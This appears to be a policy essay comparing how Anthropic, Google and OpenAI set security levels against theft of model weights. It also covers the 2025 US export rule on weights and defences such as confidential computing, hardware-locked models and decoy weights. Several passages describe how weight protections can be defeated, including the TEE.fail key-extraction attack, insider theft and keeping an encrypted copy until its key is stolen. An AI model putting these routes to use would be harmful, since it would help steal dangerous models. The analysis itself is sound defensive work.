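The main public commitments are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Each sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and describes the security a model needs once it crosses them.

| Developer | Models that help people make weapons | Models that speed up or automate AI research |
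|---|---|---|
| Google | Level 2+, aimed at insiders and well-resourced groups other than states | Level 3 for a substantial speed-up, level 4 for full automation |
| Anthropic | Individuals and small teams for known weapons; well-resourced groups for new ones, at roughly level 4 | All attackers, including leading states, at roughly level 4 |
| OpenAI | "External and internal adversaries", with no level given | The same controls for a useful research assistant; no standard yet for full automation |

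Google gives the clearest reasons. Its level 2+ is RAND's level 2 plus measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Google accepts that a leak of a model that helps with chemical or biological weapons could be highly damaging, because some of these weapons are hard to defend against. It still recommends only level 2+, because it thinks the people such a model would help most have modest resources and are unlikely to be able to carry out an OC3 theft. Google considers who would use the model, but assumes that the user and the thief are the same person.

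Google concedes that well-resourced states might want a model that is good at hacking. It still recommends level 2+ security, because defenders could automate their work and society could adapt after a theft. Google is judging how much damage the thief could do, and it may be too optimistic about timing, since an attacker can start using a stolen model before defenders have fixed the flaws it finds.

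Anthropic distinguishes between two kinds of weapons risk. The first comes from a model that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The developer of such a model should be able to argue that neither its products nor a theft would make individuals and small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe, which requires precautions against opportunistic theft. The second comes from a model that can replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design new weapons. Here Anthropic is concerned about a team that has millions of dollars and includes people with recent PhDs. Such a team could easily rent the two servers needed to run one copy of the reference model, so roughly level 4 security makes sense for a model with this ability.

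In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the threats covered by the security standard it then applied to its most capable models. It argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that the few employees who could steal the model would add little to that risk. Like Google's reasoning about weapons, this holds only if the thief doesn't pass the file on.

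OpenAI requires the same security controls for every model that reaches its "High" threshold in biology, hacking or AI research. These include encryption, separation of duties and regular outside audits. OpenAI doesn't exclude any attacker, but it also doesn't specify how capable an attacker the controls must withstand. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company meets its legal obligations, mentions insiders but doesn't specify a capability level for outside attackers either. Neither document bases the level of security on what a thief could do with the weights.

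OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no security standard for models at the higher "Critical" threshold, but it commits the company to halting further development until it has specified one. In 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the new controls included stronger protection and encryption for model weights. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold in hacking.

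### Why automated research gets stricter rules

Google recommends more security for models that automate AI research than for models that help with weapons. Full automation could let a thief with "adequate computational resources" develop far more powerful models in a short time. Such a thief is probably a state or a large company, and a state with that much computing power is also likely to have skilled hackers. Most of those who could use the model this way could therefore also steal it, so weaker security would be hard to justify.

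Google recommends security level 3 for a model that only speeds up research. It expects most of the speed-up to come from models built into a company's workflows, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. The evidence on AI research supports this, since a thief doesn't get the developer's internal tools or experienced staff.

Google also tests for the two dangers differently. When it assesses weapons risk, it assumes that other people might work harder than its own testers to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. For AI research, it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does, so it can treat its own progress as evidence of what a thief might achieve.

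Anthropic's recommendation for automated research covers every user, including those backed by leading states. It also covers malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive. But level 4 may not be enough to meet it, because a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for one of the few OC5 operations the top cyber powers carry out.

Anthropic makes one exception based on how a thief would behave. Developers bound by the same credible safety rules would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. A rival laboratory might be able to use a stolen model, but Anthropic assumes the rules would keep it from doing so recklessly. The exception would work only if someone enforced the rules across borders.

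### Recommendations and promises

Much of this is advice to the whole industry. For models that help with known weapons, Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. In an earlier policy, the company described the security standard for these as high protection against attackers other than states. For automated research, it promises ambitious projects to find better defences against the world's best-resourced attackers, but doesn't promise to reach level 4. If it had a clear lead over its competitors, it would delay development until it could make a strong safety case. If all its competitors had strong safety measures, it would delay until its own measures matched theirs.

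*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, the company had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic therefore expects to need roughly level 4 security by its own standards, but it has not firmly committed to having it in place. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, which makes the gap less urgent but is little evidence about later models.

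Google also allows itself to accept weaker security if comparable public models have weaker security, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The first exception makes some sense, because a thief can choose the least protected of several similar models. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed level 2+ but criticised the company for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

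### The export control on weights

The US government briefly tried to control weights by law. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with broad exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. Officials argued that such models could help people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that stolen weights could spread anywhere in the world almost at once.

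The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less capable than the best open-weight one. This was sensible, because there is little point in restricting a model if a thief can download a better one for free.

The threshold was a poor guide to how useful a stolen file would be. The reference model's final training run took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth of the threshold, so exporting the model would not have required a licence. If its developer had trained it on 167 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, it would have reached the threshold without becoming any harder to run.

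Export licensing mainly affects where companies keep their own copies of the weights. It can't stop a hacker, who is already breaking the law, but if fewer foreign data centres hold the weights, thieves have fewer places to steal them from.

The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections applied to the rule as a whole and mostly concerned chips, so they did not settle whether a narrower control on weights would be worthwhile.

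### When a thief can't use the model

Developers have a reasonable case for spending less on keeping out thieves who couldn't use the model, because that leaves more money and staff time for stopping dangerous ones. If the only likely thieves have no way to run the model, strict security may cost more than it saves.

The case for worrying less about thieves who probably couldn't run the weights is weaker if they can sell the file. Suppose an employee has a 1% chance of stealing the weights in a given year and, after stealing them, a 5% chance of managing to run them alone. The chance that the weights are stolen and used that year is 0.05%. If there is also a 50% chance that the stolen file reaches someone else who can run it, the total rises about tenfold, to 0.5%. Planners should therefore judge a thief by the most capable likely buyer, which could be a state.

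A thief could also publish the file, as happened with LLaMA. This is a weak point in Anthropic's argument about insiders, because a single employee could give anyone a model without outside filters. Anthropic may still be right that jailbreaks would reach more people, since most people couldn't run a model as large as the reference model at a useful speed, whereas jailbreaking a public chatbot takes only a web browser. But a company can't recall a leaked file the way it can fix a jailbreak, and anyone with two servers could sell access to the leaked model.

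As hardware gets cheaper, more people will be able to run an old stolen model. Renting enough H200s to run the reference model at 4 bits per parameter costs about $482,000 a year. If that price halved every two years, it would fall to $50,000 in about six and a half years. It could take longer, since rental prices rose in 2026. By then, open-weight models would almost certainly be much better than the stolen model at most tasks.

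A stored copy of stolen weights is more worrying in the hands of a state that is short of chips. The file fits on a portable drive, and the state's chip supply could change much faster than prices do. Beijing could, for example, let in the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. A developer that had accepted weaker security because of the chip shortage could not then get its weights back.

The value of a stored copy depends on what the thief wants it for. An advantage in writing software lasts only until open-weight models catch up. Help with a biological weapon stays dangerous until there is a good defence against the weapon, and the thief may need to run only one copy of the model to get that help. A stored copy would be particularly valuable if developers began filtering dangerous knowledge out of later open-weight models, because it would still contain that knowledge.

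These problems weaken the case for giving weapons-related models less protection than research models. Google is right that automated research could lead to every other dangerous ability, but a thief needs a great many chips to automate research and may lose the advantage within months. A thief with a model that helps design weapons needs few chips and can wait to use it. Anthropic's recommendation of roughly level 4 for models that help create new weapons fits this difference better than Google's level 2+.

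### Making the stolen copy useless

A developer doesn't have to predict who could use a stolen file if the file won't work for anyone else. Ordinary encryption partly achieves this. OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and while they move between machines. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder may be able to copy them then.

Confidential computing can also protect the weights during use. The chip uses a secret key, built in by its manufacturer, to sign a report on its identity and software. The developer's key server checks the report and sends the decryption key only to approved chips. The chip then decrypts the weights inside protected memory that even the host machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read. A thief who copies the file from storage gets only encrypted data, and can't decrypt it by buying more chips unless the key server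 approves them.

Nvidia has sold accelerators with this feature since the H100, but it has weaknesses. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look like a secure one. The attack requires physical access to a server, so the threat comes more from data-centre staff or a state that can send agents than from a distant hacker.

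Developers could also make a model depend on particular hardware. In 2020, Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava trained image-recognition models whose calculations relied on a secret key inside the chip. Without the key, the models' accuracy fell by between 73% and 80%. This shows that the idea can work, but those models were tiny compared with a modern language model, which has to run across many chips.

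Other measures are still proposals. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research which areas of AI security mattered most. Confidential computing for weights and other key components came fourth. A tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights, which engineers have yet to design and build, came eighth. Some of the people who wrote the paper work for a security company that could profit from its recommendations, but the company mainly does testing and auditing, not hardware.

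A cheaper defense is to plant fake model weights for thieves to find. In 2024 Anthropic said it planned to do this in its own systems to detect intruders. A thief who took a convincing fake might spend weeks trying to run it, and one who knew about the practice would have to test even a genuine file before selling it.

Even when weights are locked to approved hardware, an intruder who takes control of an approved server may be able to use the model there without copying it. Researchers training a model also need more access to its weights than a customer-facing service does, so a developer might protect its released models well but leave its newest one easier to steal.

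A thief can also keep an encrypted file and try to steal the key later. If the developer switches to a new key, the old one still opens the stolen copy. To keep that copy locked, the developer would have to destroy every copy of the old key before anyone steals one.
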